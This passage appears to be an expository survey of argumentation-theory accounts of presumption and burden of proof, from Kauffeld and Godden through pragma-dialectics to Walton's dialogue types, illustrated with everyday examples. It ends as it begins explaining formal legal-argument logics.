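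Godden's new example was drunk driving. Because everyone has a duty and good reasons to drive sober, we may presume that any given driver is sober. Then a man stumbles out of a bar, slurring his words and smelling of alcohol, and starts his car. Heavier penalties and more publicity might keep other people from driving drunk, but they wouldn't make it any more reasonable to presume that this man is sober. Godden held that we may still presume sobriety *of* him, in the sense that we can hold him to it and punish him, though we may no longer presume *that* he is sober. Harvey Siegel, who commented on Godden's paper, doubted that we may still presume sobriety even *of* him, because he couldn't see how anyone remains entitled to expect sobriety from a man who is plainly drunk.

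Kauffeld (2013), in *The epistemic relevance of social considerations in ordinary day-to-day presumptions*, answered that his critics had skipped a step between the soldier's duty and the raised flag. The inference also supposes that the soldier would rather raise the flag than face punishment, which may be false. If he keeps oversleeping, he evidently doesn't care enough about the punishment, so the inference fails, although his duty is unchanged. Kauffeld then separated two presumptions. The presumption that the soldier *is to* raise the flag depends on his commander having given a proper order, which we presume because the commander would not risk a rebuke for abusing his authority. Evidence that the soldier is lazy doesn't affect this presumption, but it defeats the presumption that he *will* raise the flag, which depends on the soldier himself.

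This answers the objection about the soldier, and the middle step was already in Kauffeld's 2002 definition. It also works for the driver, since a man who has just got into his car drunk is clearly not deterred by the penalty. But giving this answer means accepting much of Godden's argument. He argued that a duty supports a prediction only if there is reason to think the person will fulfil it, for example because he generally does what he ought to or because the stakes are high enough. Kauffeld's middle step supplies such a reason.

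Godden had also asked why we *ought* to reason as we ordinarily do. Kauffeld replied that our ordinary practice has a presumption in its favour and should stand until someone shows that it is incoherent or seriously flawed. This is an odd defence, because it resembles Whately's presumption in favour of existing institutions, which Kauffeld had criticised.

Marcin Lewiński's *Argumentation theory without presumptions* (2017) argues that we don't need a theory of presumption to account for the presumption of veracity, because more familiar ideas already cover it. Examples are the principle of charity, by which we interpret other people as mostly reasonable and truthful, and the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational maxims, one of which is not to say things for which you lack adequate evidence. Pragma-dialecticians had made a similar suggestion about the maxims. These ideas may be enough for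 Smith's promise to be home by seven, but they don't explain, as Kauffeld's account easily does, why a deposit gives strangers more reason to trust a borrower.

After Kauffeld died in 2017, Godden returned to the comparison in *On the Normativity of Presumptions* (2022), quoting the three-step version of the inference from Kauffeld's last reply. He separates what makes a presumption binding on people from what makes it well founded. Kauffeld's account is strongest on what makes it binding. Godden had already granted in 2011 that arguers can see why their own commitments bind them, which is what Sidgwick could not find in Whately. But the soldier's commitment is not enough to make the presumption well founded. Someone also has to know whether he actually gets up in the morning.

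The two sides still disagree about whether someone who rejects a presumption must give a reason. Godden and Walton hold that they must, and that a theory of presumption should explain when. Kauffeld holds that Smith's wife can doubt he will be home by seven without owing him anything, and that people come to owe each other arguments mainly through the responsibilities they take on when they speak.

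## Pragma-dialectics: whoever advances a standpoint must defend it

In pragma-dialectics, people who put forward a standpoint have to defend it when somebody doubts it, whatever it is about and whoever is asking. Kauffeld thought that a teacher who tells her class how she has always marked late papers may answer a doubtful student with "Believe me", but pragma-dialecticians don't accept that reply.

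Pragma-dialectics comes from the University of Amsterdam. According to *Delivering The Goods In Critical Discussion* (1998), its founders, Van Eemeren and Grootendorst, began work on it in the 1970s, inspired by the philosopher Karl Popper, and named it after pragmatics (the study of how people use language) and dialectics (the study of critical dialogue). They treat argumentation as a way of resolving a difference of opinion. They describe an ideal procedure, the *critical discussion*, and judge real arguments by whether they help or hinder a resolution.

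Suppose Ida and Paul share an office, and their fig tree is losing its leaves. Ida says it is getting too much water, and Paul isn't sure. This is the *confrontation stage*, in which a difference of opinion comes to light. In the *opening stage* they settle their roles, their rules and the premises they share. Ida will defend her standpoint, Paul will criticise her defence, and both accept the care instructions on the pot. In the *argumentation stage* Ida gives her reasons (the soil is still wet ten days after anyone watered it) and Paul questions them. In the *concluding stage* they decide on the result, and either Paul gives up his doubt or Ida withdraws her standpoint. Real colleagues would probably not go through an explicit opening stage, but the model helps an analyst work out what they took for granted.

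### The duty and the reason for it

*The Rabbit In The Hat* (2002) counts seventeen rules in the 1984 version of the theory, which van Eemeren and Grootendorst later recast as ten. They explain the burden-of-proof rule in a chapter of their 2004 book, which appeared in Spanish as *Reglas para una discusión crítica* (van Eemeren and Grootendorst, 2009). Anyone may advance or doubt any standpoint, regardless of rank, and anyone who doubts one may challenge its holder to defend it. The holder must accept the challenge, and her duty lasts until she has successfully defended the standpoint or withdrawn it. She may postpone the discussion because she is busy or wants to check her facts, but this does not end her duty.

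Van Eemeren and Grootendorst reject the idea that a claim is reasonable only once somebody has given it a final justification. They follow the philosopher Hans Albert, who argued that final justification is impossible. If every reason needs a further reason, people must give reasons forever, argue in a circle, or stop at some arbitrary point and treat it as beyond criticism. A critical rationalist instead assumes that any belief may be mistaken and asks people to test their beliefs. Paul can't test Ida's standpoint unless she has to answer him. Her duty to defend it is part of a division of labour and doesn't depend on how plausible the standpoint is.

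A test also has to start somewhere, so Ida argues from premises that Paul accepts and can stop when she reaches one. *Pragma Dialectics and the Function of Argumentation* (2006), which examines the theory mainly as an account of how people gain knowledge, calls it "consensualistic". If the label on the pot belonged to another plant, Ida could defend a false standpoint without breaking a rule. Van Eemeren and his colleague Peter Houtlosser accept this in *Strategic Maneuvering with the Burden of Proof* (2001). They hold that a successful defence shows only that the standpoint is tenable given the other party's concessions and criticisms, and that it is a fallacy to conclude from this that the standpoint is true.

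In their view, Ida has discharged her burden of proof once she has answered all Paul's relevant questions thoroughly enough to satisfy him. Paul could abuse this by never being satisfied. They count repeating a question after a satisfactory answer as a fallacy, but two people alone in an office may disagree about whether the answer was satisfactory. If Ida fails, she has to withdraw her standpoint, but Paul hasn't shown that the tree is getting the right amount of water. Claiming that he had would be an argument from ignorance. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser accept such an argument only where people have to decide or act at once.

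### Two exceptions

Ida doesn't have to defend her standpoint twice against the same person, from the same premises and under the same rules. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst borrow this exception from the legal principle that nobody should stand trial twice for the same offence. Paul may ask again, but she may refuse. She would have to defend it again if another colleague challenged her, or if she and Paul found that the label was wrong.

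She also owes no defence to a challenger who won't accept any shared premises or rules of discussion. If Paul rejects the label, the wet soil and every gardening book, and won't say what would persuade him, no defence could resolve the matter. The exception is narrow, and Diane still owes a defence to Steve, Bodlović's flat-Earther, because even he accepts some premises. She may think the discussion hopeless, and van Eemeren and Grootendorst advise people not to start a discussion if they can't agree on premises and rules.

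### Ways of evading the burden

As long as Paul only doubts Ida's standpoint, the difference of opinion is *non-mixed*, and only Ida has a burden of proof. *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here* (van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels, 2002) describes several ways she might try to escape it. She could present her standpoint as self-evident, with a phrase like "It goes without saying that". She could guarantee it personally by telling Paul to take it from her, so that he has to agree or openly show that he doesn't trust her. Or she could word it to be immune to criticism, as in the paper's example "By nature women are nosy". If someone mentions a woman who isn't nosy, Ida can reply that the woman is going against her nature.

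She could also shift the burden to Paul. In another of their examples, a speaker claims that journalists get more subjective every day. When asked how so, the speaker invites the other person to explain that journalists are as objective as they used to be. The other person had only asked a question, but would have a standpoint to defend if they accepted the invitation.

Using words such as "clearly" or "obviously" doesn't prove that a speaker is evading the burden of proof. *Qualifying standpoints* studies these adverbs as devices for managing that burden. If Ida says the tree is obviously getting too much water and shows Paul the wet soil when he asks, she has defended her standpoint. She evades the burden only if she relies on the word "obviously" instead of giving a reason.

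The teacher's "Believe me" is a personal guarantee. She could protest that she was only giving her class information, but in pragma-dialectics an informative remark becomes a standpoint once a listener makes clear that he doesn't accept it. A pragma-dialectician would therefore ask her to support her claim with evidence from her mark book.

Critics can evade the burden of proof too. Paul may be convinced the tree is getting the right amount of water, and argue for that throughout, while insisting that he is only asking questions.

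### When both sides hold a standpoint

If Paul says outright that the tree is not getting too much water, he and Ida hold opposing standpoints, so the difference of opinion is *mixed* and each has a burden of proof. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst therefore think the usual question of which one has *the* burden is a mistake. Ida and Paul need only decide who will defend first. Whately's presumption could help them choose an order if they both accepted it, but whoever went second would still have to defend their standpoint. If they can't agree on an order, the discussion probably won't take place, but each will still have a burden of proof.

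People who refuse to defend their side of a mixed dispute often say that the other side has to prove its case. Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels tested what people think of this by asking 70 Dutch secondary-school pupils to rate the last reply in each of 32 short dialogues from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). In one, Eric wants to raise the speed limit from 120 to 150 kilometres an hour and asks Peter why it should stay as it is. Peter replies that Eric should explain why it should be 150.

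The pupils rated refusals like Peter's as unreasonable, as the theory predicts. But they were more lenient when the speaker was defending an existing policy or a common belief than when the issue was neutral, such as whether a politician was suitable for parliament. They saw nothing wrong when somebody accused of cheating on a partner refused to prove his innocence. In *The Opening Stage* (2009), on mixed differences of opinion, the same researchers remark that their respondents' views seem closer to Whately's. The pupils were all 17 or 18 and from one country, but their answers suggest that people who have never studied argumentation presume, to some extent, in favour of what exists.

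The researchers don't count the accused partner's refusal as a fallacy either, because it may be impossible to prove that one has not cheated. In 2001 van Eemeren and Houtlosser had proposed a similar general rule, that the party whose standpoint is easier to defend should begin. They admitted that this works only if the parties agree to apply it, and they gave a different answer the following year.

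### Seven turns

*A Pragmatic View of the Burden of Proof* (van Eemeren and Houtlosser, 2002) begins with a *dialectical profile*, a map of the moves open to each party at one point in a discussion. If Ida issues the first challenge, the profile runs as follows.

| Turn | Move |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ida challenges Paul to defend his standpoint. |
| 2 | Paul refuses. |
| 3 | Ida asks him why. |
| 4 | Paul challenges Ida to defend hers. |
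| 5 | Ida agrees to begin, or she refuses. |
| 6 | If she refuses, Paul asks her why. |
| 7 | Ida may propose that they discuss the order, but she may not challenge Paul again, because she did so in turn 1. |

The profile prevents Ida and Paul from endlessly repeating the same demand to each other. The order of defence becomes an issue only after Paul has returned the challenge, and it is then up to Ida, who challenged first, to propose discussing it. But the profile doesn't determine what they should decide.

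### The vase and the train

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser compare two short dialogues. In one, a speaker accuses a man of dropping and breaking her purple vase. He denies it, and she tells him to make her believe that. In the other, a speaker says that Jan is leaving for Warsaw tomorrow at ten. The listener doubts this, the speaker asks whether it isn't so, and the listener answers that as far as he knows the train leaves at nine twenty. Both disputes are mixed, and in both the first speaker expects the listener to argue first. That seems acceptable with the train but not with the vase.

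Their explanation starts from the Interaction Principle, a rule of conversation that forbids people to say things their listeners won't find acceptable. Since speakers commit themselves to following it, we may presume that what they say is acceptable, just as we presume that drivers will stop at a red light. This presumption holds as long as what a speaker says does not conflict with the *pragmatic status quo*, the premises that she and her listener both accept, openly or tacitly, and that define their relationship.

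The claim that the train was at ten conflicted with nothing that the two people discussing Jan had taken for granted. The speaker therefore has the presumption, and the listener has to argue first because he was the first to depart from what they seemed to agree on. Once he has justified his objection, perhaps with a timetable, the speaker has to defend the claim or give it up. The owner of the vase and the person she accuses presumably took it for granted that he hadn't damaged her property. Her accusation conflicts with that, so it has no presumption, and she has to argue first.

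Everyone in the two dialogues has a duty to defend a standpoint, but only the listener in one and the accuser in the other have to do it straight away. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser call this extra duty the *burden of initiative*, an idea they take from the philosopher Charles Hamblin. They also use it to explain what happens after someone makes a prima facie case. Rescher thought that such a case passes an evidential burden to the other side, but they think it passes only the initiative, and each party keeps its burden of proof.

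The pragmatic status quo depends on the particular people who are talking. It need not match what society believes, as Whately's prevailing opinion does, or what is plausible, as in Rescher's account. If two friends both believe that the moon landings were faked, whichever one changes his mind has to argue first. *Burden Of Proof* (1998) similarly makes the allocation of the burden depend on the setting, because accepted opinion can vary with the audience.

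### From two speech acts to all of them

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser present their account as a generalisation of Kauffeld's idea that proposing and accusing create burdens. Kauffeld had pointed out that both may go against the listener's interests. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser take this to mean that both go against the listener's view of the relationship. Someone making a proposal asks the listener to change what he expected of the relationship in future, and someone making an accusation asks him to change how he sees it now.

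This lets them extend the idea to other speech acts, using the philosopher John Searle's classification. Promises usually fit what the listener already wants, while requests often don't. Some assertions, such as informing and explaining, add to what the listener accepts without contradicting it. Others, such as claiming and accusing, are attempts to make him accept something he didn't before.

The general version leaves out Nadia's promise to her allotment society, which in Kauffeld's account is part of why she owes it reasons. People can depart from shared premises without promising anything. When Kauffeld's householder tells an obnoxious guest to leave, he upsets the guest's view of their relationship, but Kauffeld thinks he needn't prove that he owns the house. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser could reply that both men accept that the house is his and that owners decide who stays, so a guest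 who objects is the one departing from what they share. That reply works for an ordinary guest, but not for a brother who thinks their parents left the house to both of them.

### Borrowing an order from the courts

Feteris (2010), in *The allocation of the burden of proof in mixed disputes*, agrees that both sides have a burden and argues that Whately's presumption is inadequate in many everyday disputes. The presumption places a double burden on critics of an existing arrangement, and it does not help people who start from a problem and choose among several solutions, since none of these is already in place. Where both parties recognise a status quo, they will seldom need the presumption, because people rarely assert what everybody accepts.

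But Feteris thinks argumentation theorists can learn from how courts divide the burden of proof. A legal rule typically has the form "if p, q and r, and not s, then this consequence follows". Under the Dutch rule on damages, p is an unlawful act by the defendant, q is damage to the plaintiff and r is the defendant's guilt. The plaintiff has to prove all three. The exception, s, is that the plaintiff was also guilty, and the defendant has to raise and prove it.

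She suggests treating ordinary types of argument the same way. If Ida relies on a botanist's opinion, she might have to show that he is an expert on fig trees and really said what she reports, while Paul would have to show that the botanist sells a rival brand of compost. Ida's task is then manageable because she doesn't have to rule out every reason for distrust. However, people can disagree about what belongs to the claim and what is an exception. Feteris notes that some American states require the plaintiff to prove that he was not negligent himself, while England and other states require the defendant to prove that the plaintiff was. A judge tells the parties which rule applies, but Ida and Paul would have to agree on one.

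### When the parties dispute what they share

Suppose two sisters, Hanna and Eva, share a car. Hanna mentions that she is driving it to the coast on Saturday, and Eva objects that it is her turn. Hanna thinks they agreed to alternate weekends, but Eva thinks they agreed that whoever is visiting their mother gets the car. Hanna believes she was passing on information, as the speaker did with the train, so she expects Eva to defend her claim first. But Eva hears a claim that goes against their agreement, so she expects Hanna to go first.

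The pragmatic status quo contains only what both parties accept, and the sisters share no premise about whose weekend it is. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser sometimes go by what one party supposes the shared premises to be, but not always the same party. They say an accusation departs from the status quo because it conflicts with what the listener took to be shared, and by that test Hanna has to defend her position first. But they give the remark about the train a presumption because it violated nothing as far as the speaker knew, which would mean Eva has to go first.

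In 2001 they had objected to Rescher's account on the grounds that people often disagree about what the status quo is. The objection also applies to their own account, though less strongly, because two people can ask each other what they accept more easily than they can find out what is normal. In the 2001 paper, a party who rejects a tacit premise can have it checked, and the premise stands if it passes. A text message from January might settle the matter for the sisters, but they would have no such record if they had only discussed the car over dinner.

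Van Laar and Krabbe (2011), in *The burden of criticism*, offer some help by asking more of people who merely doubt. In their example, Bruce says a test tube contains nothing alive because it contains no phosphorus, and Wilma asks whether he is sure. They think she should give any reason she has for her doubt, so that Bruce knows what to answer, although she doesn't have to prove anything. If she wants to withdraw a common presumption, for instance that nothing lives without phosphorus, she should argue that it has become doubtful. By this standard, Eva would have to give a reason for abandoning alternate weekends, but only if she agreed that they had once been the arrangement.

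Macagno points out that a proponent could use this idea to reverse the burden of initiative by asking for the critic's grounds instead of defending his own standpoint. Hanna could do this by demanding to know why Eva doubts her and treating every answer as too vague.

In theory, neither sister loses much by going first, because the other must still defend her own standpoint afterwards. In practice, one of them may do better if the discussion never starts. If the car keys are in Eva's kitchen, for example, she can keep the car by disputing who should begin until Saturday is over.

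## Walton: burdens set at the start of a dialogue and shifted within it

Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher, thought that any argument on a controversial subject could go on indefinitely, since each side can always answer the other. In his 1988 paper *Burden Of Proof*, he argued that only a burden of proof prevents this. If people settle at the start what each of them has to establish, and how firmly, they can tell after a limited number of moves whether anyone has done it. He was still revising the theory in his 2014 book *Burden of Proof, Presumption and Argumentation*.

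Like the pragma-dialecticians, Walton treats an argument as a dialogue with rules. Two parties take turns, and each has a *commitment set*, the propositions it has accepted so far. If one party grants that a roof leaks, the other can use that as a premise without proving it. The dialogue also has a goal, and Walton allows goals other than resolving a difference of opinion.

### Global and local burdens

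A *global* burden determines what someone must have established by the end of the dialogue, while a *local* burden belongs to a single move. In Walton's example, a member of parliament asks why her constituents are the targets of "savage and unacceptable" cutbacks, and the government replies that it is retraining employees and acting humanely. Walton thinks the government concedes too much with this reply. Her question contains the assertion that the cutbacks are savage, which the government could have asked her to support. She took on a local burden by asking the question, whichever side had the global burden.

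According to Walton, the global burden depends on the propositions the parties set out to prove, the rules of the dialogue, how plausible those propositions are at the outset, and any special presumption the setting requires. In an emergency, for example, a doctor who can't tell whether a patient's life is in danger should presume that it is, as long as the downsides of acting are acceptable. As in pragma-dialectics, both parties have a burden if they hold opposed positions, but only one does if the other merely doubts.

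A claim that starts out implausible usually carries a heavier burden of proof, but the parties can choose rules that offset this. On a Canadian television programme called *The Great Debate*, the audience voted before and after two speakers argued, and the winner was the speaker who had gained support. Walton turned this into a rule about plausibility, under which a side wins if its claim gains more plausibility than the other side's. If the plausibility of the first side's claim goes from *x* to *y* during the debate, and that of the other side's claim goes from *u* to *z*, the first side wins if *y* − *x* is greater than *z* − *u*.

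Suppose a speaker wants to ban private cars from a city. During the dialogue, the plausibility of her claim rises from 0.2 to 0.4, while that of her opponent's claim falls from 0.8 to 0.7. Walton counts a loss as a gain of zero, so she wins, even though her opponent's claim is still more plausible. If neither speaker gains anything, neither has met the burden of proof.

The global burden also determines when people may argue from a lack of proof. Walton describes a woman who sues a dry cleaner for losing her dress. She has lost the receipt, and the cleaner's books contain no record of the dress, so the judge rules against her. She can't reply that the cleaner hasn't proved she never brought it in. Both arguments draw a conclusion from a lack of proof, but only the judge's is reasonable, because the burden is on the customer.

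### The burden that stays and the burden that moves

Walton (2008), in *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence*, used more precise terms from law. The parties set the *burden of persuasion* at the opening stage and it stays fixed, while an *evidential burden*, like Rescher's, shifts between them during the argumentation stage. Walton also discussed the tactical burden that Prakken and Sartor distinguish, and he helped develop Carneades, a formal model of argument that can represent such burdens.

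He illustrates the evidential burden with an English statute on theft. If the prosecution proves that a man was carrying an article made or adapted for burglary, this counts as evidence that he meant to use it for burglary. The man then has to offer some explanation, perhaps that he is a locksmith on his way to a job. If he offers none, the court will accept that he had the article for burglary.

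*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* uses an example from outside the courtroom, given by John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of evidence law. An owner wants an investor to put money into his property, and a third person opposes the investment. The investor will agree only if she learns that the property would be profitable. The owner has the burden of persuasion, because the investor will do nothing if she remains in doubt. The opponent doesn't have to show that the property would lose money. But Wigmore points out that saying nothing is risky for the opponent, who can't tell how strong an argument the investor needs.

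In the paper's continuation of the example, the owner cites a town planner who turns out to be his brother-in-law. The argument might develop like this:

| Move | What the speaker says | Kind of move | Who has the evidential burden now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alma | My shop would be a profitable investment. | Assertion | Alma |
| 2. Bernard | Why? | Challenge | Alma |
| 3. Alma | A town planner says that property on Mill Lane will go up in value. | Argument from expert opinion | Bernard |
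| 4. Bernard | Isn't he biased? He's your brother-in-law. | Critical question, with a supporting fact | Alma |
| 5. Alma | He is my brother-in-law, but two planners I've never met agree with him. | Further argument | Bernard |
| 6. Bernard | What are they basing that on? | Critical question | Alma |
| 7. Alma | The new station. The railway says it will open in 2029, so can we take that as given unless something turns up? | Proposed presumption | Bernard |
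| 8. Bernard | All right. | Acceptance | Bernard |
| 9. Alma | Shops near the last three new stations gained a fifth in value within two years. | Argument that relies on the presumption | Bernard |
| 10. Bernard | This letter from the railway says the opening is on hold. | Rebuttal of the presumption | Alma |

Alma has the burden of persuasion throughout the dialogue. If Mira had to decide after move 5, when Bernard had the evidential burden, Alma would not win automatically, because Mira would still have to find the planners convincing enough to part with her money. After move 10, Alma has both burdens and will fail unless she can answer the letter.

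Move 3 is defeasible because experts are usually, but not always, right about their own field. Walton calls common patterns of argument like this one *argumentation schemes* and gives each a list of *critical questions* that can expose its weaknesses. The questions about an expert's opinion include whether she knows the relevant field, whether she is trustworthy, whether other experts agree with her and what evidence she has.

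Asking such a question does not always move the burden. In a dialogue by Erik Krabbe, which Walton discusses, Wilma says that the fine skating weather will hold, citing the forecast. Bruce replies, "So what?" Wilma answers that forecasts are usually reliable and asks why this one should be different, and Bruce then has to give a reason. If Bernard had asked about bias at move 4 without mentioning the brother-in-law, Alma could have given a similar answer.

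### Why the type of dialogue matters

Alma, Bernard and Mira are having a *persuasion dialogue*, whose goal is to settle a conflict of opinions. In 1995 Walton and Krabbe distinguished it from five other basic types of dialogue: inquiry, negotiation, information-seeking, deliberation and the quarrel (which they call eristic dialogue). A burden of persuasion is what people have to establish for the dialogue to succeed, so it depends on what they are trying to do.

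In a persuasion dialogue, the parties have to agree on the issue at the opening stage, or the discussion may wander and never reach a conclusion. An inquiry, such as an investigation into a train crash, also requires proof, but the investigators share the burden. They need a high standard of proof because other people will build on their findings.

In a negotiation, neither side has to prove its figure. If Alma asks £60,000 for a share in the shop and Mira offers £45,000, they can settle on £50,000 without persuading each other of anything. But if Alma says that somebody else has offered £58,000, Mira can ask for evidence, and for a few moves they will be having a persuasion dialogue. In an information-seeking dialogue, Mira might ask a council clerk about local taxes on shops. The clerk ought to know the answer but has no case to argue. In a quarrel, a demand for proof is often just another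 way to hurt the other person.

Deliberation starts from a need to decide what to do, and nobody has a burden of proof until someone makes a suggestion. Walton (2010) gives the example of friends choosing a restaurant. If one says Ricardo's is best because its food is organic, the others can ask how she knows.

A conversation can also change type. Wigmore's example looks like both a deliberation, since Mira has to decide what to do with her money, and a persuasion dialogue, since Alma and Bernard are trying to convince her. The paper that extends the example concludes that the discussion shifts from deliberation to persuasion. A reader who classified it differently would place the burdens differently, so the theory is clear about where they fall only when the type of dialogue is clear.

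### Presuming as a speech act

Walton first set out his theory of presumption in 1992, and Godden and Walton reproduce its conditions. He treated presuming as a speech act between asserting and assuming. If Alma asserts something, she has to defend it when Bernard asks. If she assumes something for the sake of argument, she doesn't have to defend it. If she presumes something, Bernard has the burden if he later wants to reject it.

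The conditions come in four groups. The *preparatory conditions* require two parties in a dialogue and a presumption that is useful for their reasoning. Alma needs the opening date to use her figures about the other stations. The *placement conditions* allow her to propose the presumption openly or rely on it tacitly, but Bernard must have an opportunity to reject it. If he doesn't reject it, both are committed to it, so his silence at move 8 would have had the same effect as "All right".

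The *retraction conditions* allow either of them to withdraw the presumption later for a good reason, such as new evidence or an unusual feature of the case. Without such a reason, Bernard has to leave it in place long enough for Alma to use it, so he couldn't have withdrawn his agreement at move 10 just because her figures were awkward for him. The *burden conditions* require Alma to show at move 7 that the presumption has some practical value. After that, the burden is on Bernard if he wants to rebut it.

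Walton thought people need presumptions because proving every premise would take too long or cost too much. Alma can't prove that a station will open in 2029, and without the presumption that it will, she and Bernard might never discuss how a station would affect the value of a shop.

In 2008 Walton decided that these conditions explained how to put a presumption forward but not what a presumption is. Krabbe had made a similar point in an email, writing that he would call Walton's speech act "proposing a presumption". So Walton added a second component, on which a presumption is also the conclusion of a defeasible inference from a fact and a rule, much as in Ullmann-Margalit's account. In Alma's case, the fact is that the railway has announced a date, and the rule is that railways usually keep to such dates.

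He also distinguished presumptions from conclusions that the evidence is strong enough to support alone. Someone who vanishes from an ordinary life in a city could easily be alive five years later, so a court that treats him as dead relies on a presumption. But if a hiker disappears in mountains where many people have got lost and nobody has survived for a week, Walton thinks the lack of any sign of the hiker can itself count as evidence of death, although he admits this is controversial.

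### Arguing about the burden itself

At move 7, Alma might have told Bernard to prove that the station wouldn't open in 2029, instead of proposing a presumption. If he had then told her to prove that it would, they could have repeated these demands indefinitely. In 2007 Walton proposed a solution based on Krabbe's idea of a *metadialogue*, a dialogue about another dialogue. Alma and Bernard would suspend their argument about the shop, discuss who has the burden of proof on this point, and then resume.

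Walton wanted parties to settle the global burden before they start to argue, and to have a way of resolving disputes about the burden at every stage. They are most likely to need that method in the argumentation stage, where the burden shifts most often. The global burden should partly regulate these local shifts. Here it favours Bernard, because Alma undertook to show that the shop would be profitable and the station is part of her case. He can therefore ask her to support the date unless he has already accepted it.

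This is harder when there is no agreed global burden. Hanna and Eva could have a metadialogue about who should defend her claim to the car first, but one of them would have to begin it. Godden and Walton hold that whoever relies on a presumption rule has to defend it, but both sisters rely on one, so this doesn't settle who goes first.

The sisters might find it easier to agree on the purpose of their conversation. If they want to know what they agreed in January, they are having a persuasion dialogue, and each has something to prove. If they want to decide who needs the car most this Saturday, they are deliberating, and neither has to prove anything about January. But if they disagree about the purpose too, Walton's theory gives them no further help.

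Burden disputes also occur where nobody is willing to hold a metadialogue. Shortly after Keith Ellison became the first Muslim elected to the US Congress, the television presenter Glenn Beck asked him to "prove to me that you are not working with our enemies". Beck added that he wasn't accusing Ellison of anything. Ellison answered that nobody was more patriotic than he was and that he didn't need to prove it.

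Walton thinks the logically correct reply would have been that there was no evidence for the suggestion. But that might have sounded weak, because such an accusation can leave suspicion behind even without support. Ellison's reply put his patriotism beyond doubt, so Beck would have had to challenge it openly. It might have led to a discussion of why a new congressman should have to prove his loyalty at all, but that would have been a lot to expect from a television interview.

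### The temptation to presume everything

Godden and Walton found a problem in the speech-act theory that Walton had proposed on his own. Like an assumption, a presumption carries no burden of proof for the arguer, but it is as useful as an assertion because the opponent can't simply reject it once it harms his position. A clever arguer would therefore presume as many premises as possible, and an opponent who noticed this would refuse them all.

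They also found it unclear whether Bernard has to give a reason for refusing a presumption when Alma first proposes it. Walton sometimes wrote as if he did, which seems unfair if Alma has given no reason for the presumption. But if Bernard can refuse without a reason, he has little incentive to agree, because he wins if Mira remains in doubt and so benefits if the discussion stalls.

Walton's theory offers some ways to deal with this. The 1988 paper already rules out presuming the claim at issue, because an arguer who has to prove something and instead asks the other side to grant it is begging the question. The later theory also makes presumptions harder to justify, because Alma needs a fact and a rule and has to defend both if Bernard challenges them. She can presume the railway's date because she can point to an announcement, but she can't presume that customers will flock to the shop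 unless she has a similar basis.

Bernard may also have reasons to cooperate. If he demanded proof of every date and street name, Mira might conclude that he had no serious objection. He may also want Alma to grant some of his own premises. But someone who only wants to prevent a decision may not have these reasons.

Godden and Walton also worry about how strong a rebuttal must be. Walton required evidence that "falsifies the presumption", which suggests that Bernard must prove that the station won't open in 2029. That is a lot to ask when Alma never proved that it would. Their own account, on which a presumption is only as strong as its grounds, works better here. Alma's presumption rested on the railway's announcement, so a letter from the same railway is enough to defeat it. If Bernard had offered only a rumour, he and Alma would have had to judge whether it outweighed the announcement,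 and the account provides no way to measure that.

### Whether Walton's presumptions have anything in common

Bodlović argued in 2017 that Walton's later theory groups together things too different to form one concept. He began with two uses of presumptions. Alma's presumption helps a discussion that is stuck because she and Bernard lack good enough evidence. But Walton also applied the term to claims that everybody already accepts, so that nobody wastes time defending them. For example, a speaker at a climate conference may presume that the climate is changing, and the audience accepts this because they think the evidence is good.

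Such shared claims can also serve as starting points, so it is hard to see why presumptions should operate only at the argumentation stage, as Walton held. The objection is sound, and Walton's contrast between the city and the mountains supports it. If a conclusion stops being a presumption when the evidence is sufficient, the speaker's claim about the climate was never one. Walton could drop these cases without losing much, since he already has the term "commitments" for propositions that both parties accept.

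Another difficulty comes from a flight home from Chicago. After some turbulence, the pilot let the passengers undo their seat belts. A little later he told them to fasten the belts again, saying there was no evidence of further turbulence but it was better to err on the side of safety. Walton took the pilot to be presuming turbulence, because a fastened belt is a small nuisance and an unexpected jolt could injure someone.

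Bodlović replied that a useful presumption was supposed to need some evidence in its favour, and the pilot had none. It is also unclear what evidence could have defeated the presumption, since everything the pilot knew suggested a smooth flight, whereas there is a definite standard for defeating the presumption of innocence.

This objection is weaker. Walton's story ends with the pilot telling the passengers that they can undo their belts again, a detail that Bodlović leaves out, so the presumption did end. Also, a lack of evidence for turbulence is not strong evidence against it, since pilots sometimes meet turbulence without warning. But Walton would have to either give up the requirement that a presumption always has some evidence in its favour or stop counting the pilot's decision as a presumption.

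Walton could accept that presumptions have different grounds and still say that they all shift a burden of proof. Bodlović's most important objection is that they may not shift it. For Walton, the goal of a dialogue determines which reasons count in it. A persuasion dialogue aims to find out whether a claim is true, so the convenience of accepting a premise is irrelevant there. Without convenience as a reason, Alma has only weak evidence for the date, and weak evidence doesn't shift the burden.

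In a deliberation, convenience does count, but then a presumption is just a proposal to treat something as true. As in any practical argument, Alma has to support it with practical reasons, and Bernard has to respond only if they are good enough. Walton might say that the dialogue mixes the two types or briefly shifts from one to the other. Bodlović answers that it is unclear which norms apply to a mixture, and that after a shift the presumption is again an ordinary practical proposal.

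Walton's best reply is that a presumption changes what the parties may do afterwards. Alma and Bernard's agreement at move 8 can be a practical decision, justified by the time it saves. Once they return to whether the shop will be profitable, Alma can use the date as a premise, and Bernard can no longer ask why she believes it. He needs a reason to reopen the matter. An ordinary argument doesn't have this effect, because Bernard could go on questioning its premises.

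This reply preserves the shift in burden, but it also means Bernard's burden comes largely from his own agreement. If he had refused at move 7, Alma would have had to support the date or find another argument. The statute, however, puts the burden on the man with the burglar's tools whether he agrees or not.

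## Formal models of burdens of proof in legal argument

Researchers in artificial intelligence and law build logics that take as given the burdens the law assigns, like the one on the man with the burglar's tools. They use these logics to determine, from the arguments on each side, whether anyone has met those burdens. Prakken and Sartor explain such a logic to readers who know only ordinary deductive logic.

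### How one argument defeats another

Suppose Lotte, who is seventeen and married, sells her bicycle to a neighbour, and her father says the sale is void. Under the Dutch rules that Prakken and Sartor use as an example, anyone who is not a minor can make a valid sale. The neighbour assumes that Lotte is not a minor and argues that the sale is therefore valid. Her father replies that people under eighteen are minors, and the neighbour answers that married people under eighteen are not.

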